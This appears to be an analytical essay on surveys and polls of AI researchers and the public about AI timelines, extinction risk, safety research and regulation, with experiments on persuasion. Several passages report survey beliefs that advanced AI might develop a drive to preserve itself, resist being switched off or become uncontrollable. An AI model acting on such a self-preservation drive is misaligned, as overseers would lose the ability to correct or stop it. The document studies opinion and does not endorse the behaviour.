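When AI Impacts asked respondents when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than the 50% date for HLMI. The two events look the same, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every job. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may explain part of it. Perhaps people think of problems on a screen when they read "task" and of nurses and plumbers when they read "occupation."

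Someone planning for HLMI could therefore use the same survey to justify preparing within twenty years or within seventy. The trend toward earlier dates is more reliable than either date. In 2023 the forecast date for automating every occupation was 2116, as DailyAI reported, which was 48 years earlier than in 2022. Both dates have moved closer since then.

Experts also disagree widely, which the averages don't show. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave this an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it only 30%. Experts also sometimes expect slower progress than other forecasters do. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at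 software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert answered 2030, while the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predicting events, answered 2028, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

### The chance of disaster

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the 2016 survey, which included an excerpt from Stuart Russell's case for worrying about advanced AI. Half the respondents thought I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion was unlikely to be broadly correct, and 29% thought it likely. Still, the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence, such as human extinction, and a 20% chance to an extremely good one.

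Later waves also asked about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small group of respondents changes its mind. Between a third and a half of respondents gave at least 10% in 2023, depending on the question, and 51% did in 2024, with three versions of the question combined. Opinion therefore moved less than the doubled median suggests. The response rate also fell from 15% to 10%, so part of the change may reflect who chose to answer.

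Nobody can check a probability of this kind against past cases, and small changes in the question can have enormous effects. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, discusses an example from another team's study in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Some respondents first saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, then gave their own estimates in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. If researchers' 5% fell by as much, it would be close to one in 20 million, low enough to ignore by Huw Price's standard for risks to the whole species.

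Grace replies that, as far as she knows, other researchers have not repeated this result, and that someone with a tiny probability in mind would more likely answer 0% or 1% than 5%. She is probably right that most people who answered 5% did not mean one in 20 million. But if people had a settled belief, changing the answer format should not change their answers by a factor of a million. Grace also acknowledges that it is unclear which disasters respondents had in mind. Some described outcomes other than extinction in their written comments.

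Survey answers can depend as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard University that was asked, before the event began, almost the same question as AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers. The slight difference in the question and more than two years of progress in AI may explain part of the gap, but the audience had also chosen to attend an event about the danger.

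### Who answers

In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online discussion of AI Impacts' 2023 survey, a critic worried that researchers who were unconcerned about AI had chosen not to take part. AI Impacts had spent about $138,000 paying respondents. The critic suggested inviting a random sample of perhaps 4,000 people and offering each $100 to respond. If a third of them did, the payments would total about $133,000, and AI Impacts would have a smaller sample with much less room for bias.

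To reduce selection bias, AI Impacts described the subject in its 2023 invitation only as "the future of AI progress". Extinction first came up on the third page of questions, and about 95% of the people who answered anything reached the end, so few can have quit because of the topic. Grace also looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people. Their median estimate of the risk was 5%, the same as everyone else's.

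This is a good reply to the charge that committed activists produced the result, but it also makes the result less useful for finding hidden concern. Some of these respondents could not remember ever thinking about the subject, and a researcher who first considers it during a survey and answers 5% has not been hiding a worry from colleagues.

Non-response leaves a wide range of possible answers. In 2024 about 760 people gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar disaster. They would make up about 4% of the addresses AI Impacts wrote to if everyone who didn't respond would have given a lower figure, and the share would be about 96% if all of the non-respondents would have agreed with them. The true share is unlikely to be near either extreme, but it can't be determined exactly from the survey. Even 4% contradicts the old claim that nobody who works on AI worries about such disasters.

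Grace found that women were about two thirds as likely as the average researcher to respond to the 2023 survey, and that they generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, but those who did gave higher probabilities of disaster, so the two biases partly cancel out.

A more serious gap is that researchers at the companies building the most powerful systems are probably underrepresented in the 2024 wave. They publish less than they used to at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to invite, yet their restraint would matter most. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives some idea of their views. It draws on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from universities and leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google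 DeepMind. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The company researchers took explosive growth more seriously than the academics did, although both groups thought AI systems might eventually improve themselves.

### Support for safety research

Researchers can say whether they want more work on safety without estimating the probability of an unprecedented disaster. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, 47% thought safety research should have a higher priority. In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues contacted 3,030 conference authors and received 524 responses. They reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that 68% held this view. The share was about 70% in AI Impacts' 2023 survey and 72% in December 2024.

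These figures fit poorly with the theory that people neglect a danger mainly because it is distant. At the 5% discount rate used earlier, a harm 45 years away counts for about 11% of its full size, and one 18 years away for about 42%. On that theory, researchers would have given the dangers of HLMI almost four times as much weight in 2024 as in 2016, with most of the increase after 2022. But support for safety research rose by 21 percentage points between 2016 and 2019, when the expected date hardly moved, and by only four points over the next five years, when the date moved much closer.

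The early rise came just after AI safety had gained respectable grants, conference workshops and a widely read list of technical problems. This fits the prediction that attention follows prestige, even when the evidence has not changed much. But Zhang and colleagues defined safety broadly, so some of the 68% may have been thinking about self-driving cars. Their respondents rated the safety of those cars, along with biased criminal-justice software, among the most important problems for companies and governments to manage.

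The later figures may also understate the growth in concern. Respondents judged whether safety should have more priority than it had at the time. Because the amount of safety research was increasing, a steady 70% could mean that researchers wanted increasing amounts of it. According to DailyAI, AI Impacts said in 2024 that the share wanting "much more" had risen sharply since 2016.

Researchers were far less united about slowing development. In the December 2024 wave, AI Impacts asked what global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Portfolio reported that 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. Most AI researchers would lose nothing from more safety research, and some would receive the grants, but they might lose a project or a job if development slowed.

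### Do people worry less because they know less?

Field tried to find out why experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. He sent his survey to 1,090 people and received answers from 111, about 10%. Most of those he contacted had published at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, but he also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, some LinkedIn contacts and members of an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge, England.

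He found two clusters of belief. People in one saw AI as a tool that its users could control. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch off any that misbehaved, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. People in the other cluster saw advanced AI as an agent that might become uncontrollable, and they expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. The averages below are on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

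| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. The differences are large enough to be interesting, but seven people, most of them from one fellowship, cannot represent a profession.

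Field's most quoted result is that 78% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though his table gives 77%. In the same survey, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% must have agreed with both statements. The two are consistent, because AI might cause a catastrophe without being AGI. Some experts may also have thought that other technical researchers should do the worrying. An expert could therefore agree that researchers should be concerned without being concerned about AGI or doing anything about it.

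Many respondents knew little about the ideas behind the warnings. A third had never heard of, or had only heard of, the alignment problem, which is the difficulty of making AI systems pursue what people want. The same was true of 58% for scalable oversight, one of the five problems illustrated with the cleaning robot, and 63% for instrumental convergence. The last figure implies that at least 37% had heard of instrumental convergence, although the figure in Field's abstract is 21%. The least concerned respondents also tended to be the least familiar with these terms. Field concluded that people communicating about safety should start by explaining the basic concepts.

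However, knowing a term is a poor test of understanding. In the same survey, 43% of respondents had never heard of empirical risk minimisation or had only heard of it, though many of them probably do it every week. It is the formal name for choosing the model that makes the fewest errors on its training data. Similarly, a researcher may have wondered whether a machine would resist being switched off without having heard the phrase "instrumental convergence".

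Concern could also lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried read about safety, apply for fellowships and take safety jobs, and learn the vocabulary as they go. If this explains the link, they should know slightly less than their colleagues about other parts of machine learning, having spent less time on them, and Field found this pattern. He also looked for safety researchers at a fellowship that attracts worried people, which would strengthen the link in his data.

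The AI Impacts surveys, which covered many more people, also help test whether unfamiliarity is the main cause of low concern. In 2023, researchers who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median probability of disaster as everyone else, and those who had thought about it a great deal gave similar or somewhat higher figures. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, the first group's median should have been much lower. Thinking about a subject isn't the same as knowing its technical terms, and a median of round numbers can conceal modest differences. Still, the comparison suggests that sorting accounts for more of Field's result than ignorance does. Randomly choosing who reads an explanation would be a better test than any correlation.

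A safety norm may be harder to form if the researchers who would speak up first leave for safety teams. Those who still design and train new systems then hear less concern from the colleagues they work with every day, even if the number of worried people in the field has not changed.

### Asking for a number and asking for a worry

In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 51% of respondents gave extinction or a similar disaster at least a 10% chance. That seems to contradict a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London, which let more than 4,000 AI researchers answer in their own words and found that 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry.

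Most of the contradiction comes from differences in the questions. If 100 researchers all think that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and is almost certain to flood the internet with misinformation, they will all answer 10% when asked for the probability of catastrophe, but they may all name misinformation when asked for their greatest worry. A newspaper could report these same beliefs as unanimous alarm based on the first question, or as complete indifference to catastrophe based on the second.

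AI Impacts' data show much the same order of concerns. When it listed possible problems over the next thirty years, 83% of respondents thought false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% thought the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46% thought so of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. That is still a large share, but AI Impacts showed respondents the scenario and let them select as many as they liked, whereas respondents to the University College London survey had to think of a single problem and put it first.

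Differences between the questions do not fully explain the gap. In the 2024 wave, 26% of respondents gave the worst outcomes at least a 25% chance. Someone who really expected those odds would probably name such an outcome when asked for their greatest worry, unless they thought it was very distant. The samples differ, so 26% and 3% are not directly comparable, but the size of the gap suggests that many people who write down a high probability do not regularly worry about it.

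AI Impacts points out that the University College London survey had a response rate of only 4% and apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys. These criticisms are fair, though AI Impacts runs the competing survey. Still, the result is hard to dismiss as an accident of sampling, since it closely matches AI Impacts' own ranking of problems.

Answers to the open question may be the better guide to everyday conduct, because researchers are rarely prompted to think about extinction when they choose their next project. Answers to the prompted question are a better guide to whether they would object if a colleague or a conference raised the danger. If half the researchers in a field consider a disaster possible but few think of it unprompted, they could accept a rule that hardly any of them would propose.

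A newer poll suggests rising alarm but is much weaker evidence. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Nearly 40% wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems, and 22.3% thought AGI already existed. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to cover the same poll, reports that more than half would slow or stop frontier development.

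Even if Cybernews had chosen its 103 people at random, the 40% could easily be nine or ten points too high or too low. Respondents only needed to have published or contributed to work on AI, including papers that had not been peer-reviewed. AI Impacts had its respondents choose between several speeds and defined its nearest equivalent to AGI differently, so the two surveys can't be used to measure how much opinion changed between them.

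### Opinions and conduct

Some of researchers' survey answers would support real safety norms. In 2019, 59% of Zhang and colleagues' respondents favoured reviewing work before publication if it had some chance of causing harm. While 84% thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% thought they must always share the trained model. A laboratory that kept a dangerous model private would therefore have faced little criticism from most other researchers. Its staff might not have known that. A survey that asks people only for their own views cannot show whether they misjudge the views of others, as happens in pluralistic ignorance.

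Research changed more slowly than opinion. About 70% of researchers wanted safety to have a higher priority, but only about 6% of the conference papers that Roytburg and Miller collected were on safety or ethics. Not everyone who wants more safety research should do it, but respondents could support a higher priority for safety while leaving the work to others, and most of them evidently did.

Zhang and colleagues also asked what researchers would do if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's involvement. Thirty-one percent said they would resign or threaten to. People can easily overestimate their courage in an imaginary situation, but in the summer of 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees did sign a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse images for the US Department of Defense.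 They objected to an existing project at their own company, and each could see that thousands of others had signed. Employees who heard a warning about AGI in 2018 had no such project to refuse to work on.

Many researchers also see less reason for restraint because they have high hopes for AI. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was more likely to have good results than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Someone who holds both views can sincerely support more safety research and keep building AI, since delay would also postpone the benefits.

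Even much greater fear does not always lead people to stop working on AI. Nautilus' *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment* recounts that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 to speak about the danger, and that several researchers publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for controlling a superintelligence. Hubinger's job is to look for dangerous behaviour in Anthropic's models, so he could hold this view and reasonably stay. Coxon said the companies kept building because they had not fully absorbed what was at stake and were racing to be first.

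## What the public thinks and how it reaches developers

The American public expected powerful AI sooner than researchers did. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 and published the results in 2019. The median respondent gave a 54% chance that by 2028 machines would do almost all economically important tasks better than the typical person. AI researchers had recently predicted that high-level machine intelligence, a somewhat harder test, would arrive around 2061. In the public survey, 82% thought AI and robots needed careful management, and 12% expected such machines to have extremely bad effects, possibly including human extinction. Still, more people supported developing AI (41%) than opposed it (22%).

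The public wanted caution years before developers had many rules. That preference could affect safety norms only if it reached developers and gave them a reason to act differently.

### Polls about the end of humanity

Pollsters have since asked Americans about extinction in several ways. YouGov published the first of the six polls below. BusinessWorld reported the second, by Reuters and Ipsos, and MarketingProfs reported the third, also by YouGov. The fourth is from Yahoo/YouGov (2025). The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes the fifth, which the research firm Public First conducted for Politico. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports the sixth, by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos.

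| Date | US adults | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| May 2023 | Not given | Whether AI poses risks to humanity | 61% agreed |
| Nov–Dec 2024 | 1,110 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 36% very or somewhat concerned |
| October 2025 | 1,770 | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
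| September 2026 | 2,064 | Risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| October 2026 | Not given | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high |

The 63% in the last two rows includes 26% who called the risk moderate. Only 37% called it significant or almost certain, which is close to the 33% who called it high in October, so the two rows don't show that fear halved in a month. "Moderate" could mean one chance in a hundred to one person and one in three to another.

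The 53% figure from October 2025 is also less reliable than it looks. Respondents had to call each prediction likely or unlikely and could not say they were unsure. When the same people were given that option in a question about AI's overall effect on humanity, 13% chose it. 61% thought AI would likely never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it would likely become so intellectually advanced that people could not control it, so at least 24% must have called both predictions likely, although the two are hard to reconcile. Many people may have used "somewhat likely" to mean only that something could happen.

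Support for a pause varies with the wording too. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI is "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, 31% preferred to continue because of the benefits, and 22% did not know, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). The same month, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that would pause advanced AI until a new federal body had set rules, and would ban superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams reported that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. These respondents judged a single proposal that said when the pause would end, rather than choosing between two arguments.

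Most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but they want to slow development, not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, on 24–28 September. In it, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. By comparison, 34% of the AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 wanted a slower pace. The questions and dates differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that developers who listen only to one another hear less support for restraint than they would outside the field.

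### What decided votes

Agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, so voters can call an issue urgent without basing their vote on it. In May 2026, nearly eight in ten registered voters told Fox News that it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). After the midterm elections that November, Brent Buchanan of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, said that AI ranked last among the factors that had driven people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

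Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that in an NBC News exit poll of the same election, 23% of voters called data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. The two polls seem to conflict, but both could be right because they asked different questions. A voter who disliked data centres but cared most about the price of petrol could call data centres a major factor in one poll and choose something else in the other. Researchers' answers about extinction also varied with the question.

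In local votes specifically about data centres, the side opposing development won 40 of 41 contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require reviews of data centres and other developments.

However, people may vote against a data centre for reasons unrelated to extinction. They complained about electricity bills, water and the environment. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called the buildings "soulless" and wondered whether they would increase surveillance. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* treats fear of extinction and anger about data centres as separate kinds of opposition to the same industry. Extinction also does not seem to be the main worry in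 the October poll by ABC and its partners, where 33% saw a high risk of it, compared with 73% for AI hacking into secure computers and 65% for AI eliminating many jobs.

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) argues that fear of AI is shallow because AI was not among the 16 domestic worries Gallup measured in March 2026. This is weak evidence, because respondents could not rank a worry that Gallup left off its list.

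### Whether fear changes what people do

As people became more worried about AI, they also used it more. In April 2025, 37% of American adults told Quinnipiac University (2025) that they had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about. By March 2026, the figure was 51% (Quinnipiac University, 2026), although people were more concerned than excited about AI. In the October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov survey, 58% had used a chatbot, and 85% of those users had found chatbots helpful. The survey's totals imply that at least 11% of respondents had used a chatbot and also thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, but they do not show whether people who fear AI use it less than others.

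People can use a chatbot and still sincerely fear AI, since one person who gives up ChatGPT loses a useful tool without noticeably reducing the risk. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 people in June and July and found that 63% of heavy AI users thought there was too little regulation, compared with 71% of people who did not use AI.

Protests have been small. SmarterArticles reports that surveys in Britain repeatedly find majority support for hard limits on superhuman systems, yet only about 300 people marched past AI companies' London offices on 28 February 2026. The campaign group PauseAI called it the largest AI safety protest ever. The march came before the resignations and warnings of September, so it doesn't show how people responded to them. Many people may also see no way to help. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans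 say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), was worried about losing his job and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

### Votes and the threat of regulation

Public opinion could reach developers through politicians, and there is good evidence for the first step, from the public to politicians. In 2025 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew in 2026, he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centres. The campaign group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some, and Texas shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott lost in November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had called his pause one "in name only" and promised a moratorium on construction.

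PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took hard lines on data centres also won governorships in Ohio and Georgia. The industry had spent heavily. Leading the Future, a political network backed by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and others, announced about $100 million in support when it launched in 2025. But *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that groups favouring rapid AI development struggled to turn their money into victories.

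It is less clear that frightened politicians make developers more careful. A company could obey every local measure by building its data centre elsewhere, without changing how it tests models or decides whether to release them. A shortage of computing power might slow development, but that would not establish a safety norm. A threat to regulate dangerous systems directly would give developers more reason for restraint.

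So far, national opinion has had less effect than local votes. In Annenberg surveys, the share of people who said there was too little regulation of AI rose from 65% in February and March 2026 to 68% in the summer. In late September, 31% of adults approved of President Trump's handling of AI. Trump nevertheless called warnings about AI a "hoax" and announced that technology leaders had signed an agreement to police themselves.

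The threat of regulation also depends on who is allowed to regulate. Public Citizen (2026) cites a November 2025 poll in which 57% of Americans opposed using a military spending bill to block state AI laws and 19% supported it. If Congress blocked state laws without passing its own, developers would face little threat of regulation from the states or Congress, however worried voters were.

### Customers, recruits and families

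Customers could press AI developers to be careful, as large drug companies did with their suppliers of synthetic DNA. Ordinary chatbot users have less leverage, and their use of AI is growing, so developers see no sign of a boycott. Business customers are more likely to apply pressure, because a bank or hospital that might be liable for an accident has more reason to ask for proof of safety.

Recruitment might matter more, because a company cannot ignore it when good engineers refuse to join. Younger Americans are also the most critical of AI. In the October ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 thought AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. In a separate YouGov survey, 43% of people who had worked in technology were concerned that some technology would end the human race, about the same share as among all Americans (41%).

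There is little evidence that such opinions keep people from taking jobs in AI. The category "ever worked in the technology industry" includes many people who have never trained a model. The Google employees who protested against military work in 2018 were reacting to their employer's actions, and the researchers who resigned or issued warnings in September 2026 knew the danger from their own work, so neither case shows that public opinion changed their minds. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford said in the Newsweek discussion that even the university's skilled student programmers were anxious about AI taking their jobs. That anxiety could put them off AI companies, but it could just as easily persuade them that an AI company is the safest place to work.

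The influence of friends and family is the hardest to document. A developer may care more about his sister's disapproval than about a poll, but she usually does not know whether he skipped a safety test. Relatives can therefore only approve or disapprove of the job as a whole. If their disapproval leads the most worried developers to resign, safety norms may become harder to establish among those who stay.

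### Fiction, news and party

Public concern may be a poor guide to how dangerous AI is. Theusch explained his worry about AI by citing "Terminator", a film in which, he said, robots came back and killed everybody. Fiction can give people a vivid picture of a threat without helping them judge how likely it is. But the film may not have caused his worry, and his main concern was self-driving trucks.

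Public attention can also fade while the technology advances. In April 2023, shortly after the release of GPT-4 and the open letter calling for a pause, YouGov found that 46% of respondents were concerned about AI ending the human race. By the end of 2024 that had fallen to 36%, too large a drop to be sampling error alone, even though systems had improved and researchers expected HLMI sooner. News coverage is a likely explanation. A developer who followed public opinion would have become less cautious during 2024 for reasons unrelated to the risk.

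Public alarm can also make researchers defensive, as it did Richard Smalley in the dispute over grey goo. A researcher who thinks the public learned about AI from films may dismiss a valid warning because frightened people repeat it.

Party loyalty could make this worse. In May 2023, 70% of Trump voters and 60% of Biden voters agreed that AI could threaten humankind. In September 2026, 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Each time, the more worried group had voted against the president in office. People may trust a technology less when the other party is in charge of regulating it, though two polls with different wording cannot establish a pattern.

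Americans are not yet as divided by party over AI as they are over many other issues. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and concluded that AI was not a polarised issue, although partisans differed in how much they trusted scientists. In the Politico poll, 17% of voters on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and Persily saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the local votes on data centres. But the parties now have reasons to fight over AI. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that a poll for the campaign group Climate Power found that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in battleground areas. If caution about AI became a Democratic cause, Republican developers might resist a safety norm they would otherwise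 accept.

### The people who bear the risk

Senator Bernie Sanders complained at a forum in September 2026 that the public had "virtually no input" into AI, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. People need technical knowledge to estimate the probability of disaster, but not to decide how large a risk to accept in return for faster medical progress. His complaint therefore doesn't depend on the public estimating that probability correctly. If a system got out of control, people who had never worked on AI or profited from it would suffer along with its developers.

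This is a good argument for consulting the public, but polls are a crude way to do it. The residents' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had months to question scientists about DNA research, but a poll respondent may see only one sentence about the issue, and a small change in its wording can move the result by 20 points. A panel like the one in Cambridge would also let developers hear objections from people who had worked to understand their research, which would make those objections harder to dismiss. AI would be harder for such a panel to address, because Cambridge could regulate laboratories inside the city, but an AI system trained in another country could harm residents of any city.

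## Experiments on persuasion and norm change

Field's survey found that worried researchers had read more about AI safety, but it could not show whether the reading made them worried. Experimenters can test for such effects by choosing at random who reads a warning, or who is placed in a group where some people push for a new rule. Most participants in the experiments below were members of the public, ordinary software developers or volunteers playing games for small sums, so some results apply to AI developers better than others do.

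### Whether distant warnings distract

Many AI ethics researchers, and the *Nature* editorial that Price criticised, held that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments, one with Americans and Britons and two with Americans only. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a possible catastrophe. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the manner of the *New York Times*.

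The catastrophe stories made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, readers also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms. The only result that favoured the critics came from the second experiment, where readers expected present harms to be less serious, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses, and the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it.

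This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed supply of worry. But participants could rate both kinds of danger highly without having to choose between them. Newspapers have limited space and ministers have limited time, so attention to extinction could still displace attention to bias there. The participants also answered straight after reading a few headlines, so the experiments don't show what effect years of such coverage would have.

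Participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read. Findings like this have led campaigners to favor messages about everyday concerns. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action, and that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people and report that the results support this view. Loke gave similar advice after studying other technologies. But somebody who joins a campaign to protect jobs may still regard AGI as science fiction, so a popular message can fail to make the distant danger more believable.

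### What machine learning researchers liked to read

Baum advised choosing messengers whom developers respect. *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* describes a small test relevant to that advice, which Vael Gates and Collin Burns ran in 2022. They randomly selected 28 researchers who had published at three leading machine learning conferences and asked them to rate eight introductory texts and talks on AI safety. The researchers scored each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was.

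The researchers preferred technical material written for people in their field, usually by their peers. Blog posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt came first. A talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on power-seeking AI came last, just below an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why deep learning might be hard to control. Gates notes that effective altruists tend to like both the talk and the essay. In their comments, the researchers often asked for empirical evidence and for the views of people who worked on AI, and objected to philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

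Readers of the study quickly noticed that Steinhardt's posts mostly argue that AI systems can change in kind as they grow, and barely mention the danger of losing control. A researcher could rate them highly and carry on working as before. Gates and Burns had asked whether people agreed with a text, but not whether it had changed their minds, so the least controversial text had an advantage. One reader concluded that researchers objected to the claim more than to how it was presented.

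Gates's own talk, which came second, fits that explanation poorly because it dealt with AI risk throughout. It also fits poorly with the idea that only insiders can persuade, because Gates was not an AI researcher. It may have helped that the talk was about what AI researchers themselves had said in interviews, and that the participants knew Gates was running the study, although Gates thought they had been quite willing to criticise. Stuart Russell's essay came only fifth, even though he is an AI researcher who co-wrote a textbook on the field.

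The study used 28 people and eight texts that differed in author, subject, length and style, so nobody can tell which difference mattered. One reader suggested a better experiment, in which everyone would read the same text but the author's name would vary. If researchers called an argument "speculative" under a philosopher's name and "thoughtful" under a famous engineer's, reputation would be the cause. Gates liked the idea but doubted that anyone would have the money or access to enough researchers to try it.

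### Showing developers a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computing professionals, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and updated it in 2018. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine starting work as lead developer at a new company. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code. Everyone then chose what they would do in 11 situations, most of them adapted from real dilemmas that programmers had described online.

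The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. One situation was modelled on the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company programmed diesel cars to cut their pollution only when they detected an official test. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 (43%) said they would write such software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not seen it (38%). Yet 100 of the 105 professionals said that ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important to success in an organisation.

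With about fifty professionals in each group, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. The code could have shifted a given decision by ten or fifteen percentage points without the change being distinguishable from chance. The control group had also just read about strong ethical standards, which made any effect of the code harder to detect. McNamara and colleagues mention earlier studies in other professions, several of which found that codes reduced unethical choices, while others found no effect.

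Still, the result gives little reason to expect a published principle to work by itself. The participants had no real colleagues, so they could not learn what their colleagues did or would condemn. A rule that a team has debated and enforced might have more influence than one its members have read for a few minutes, so the experiment is strongest as evidence against principles that developers are simply given.

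None of the 19 students who mentioned recognising the Volkswagen story would write the software, while 12 of the other 44 would. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers might behave better if they connected their decisions with well-known scandals. This would fit Loke's point about triggering events, but the experimenters did not randomly assign who knew the story. Students who follow the news may be more careful anyway, or may have known that such software had cost Volkswagen billions of dollars.

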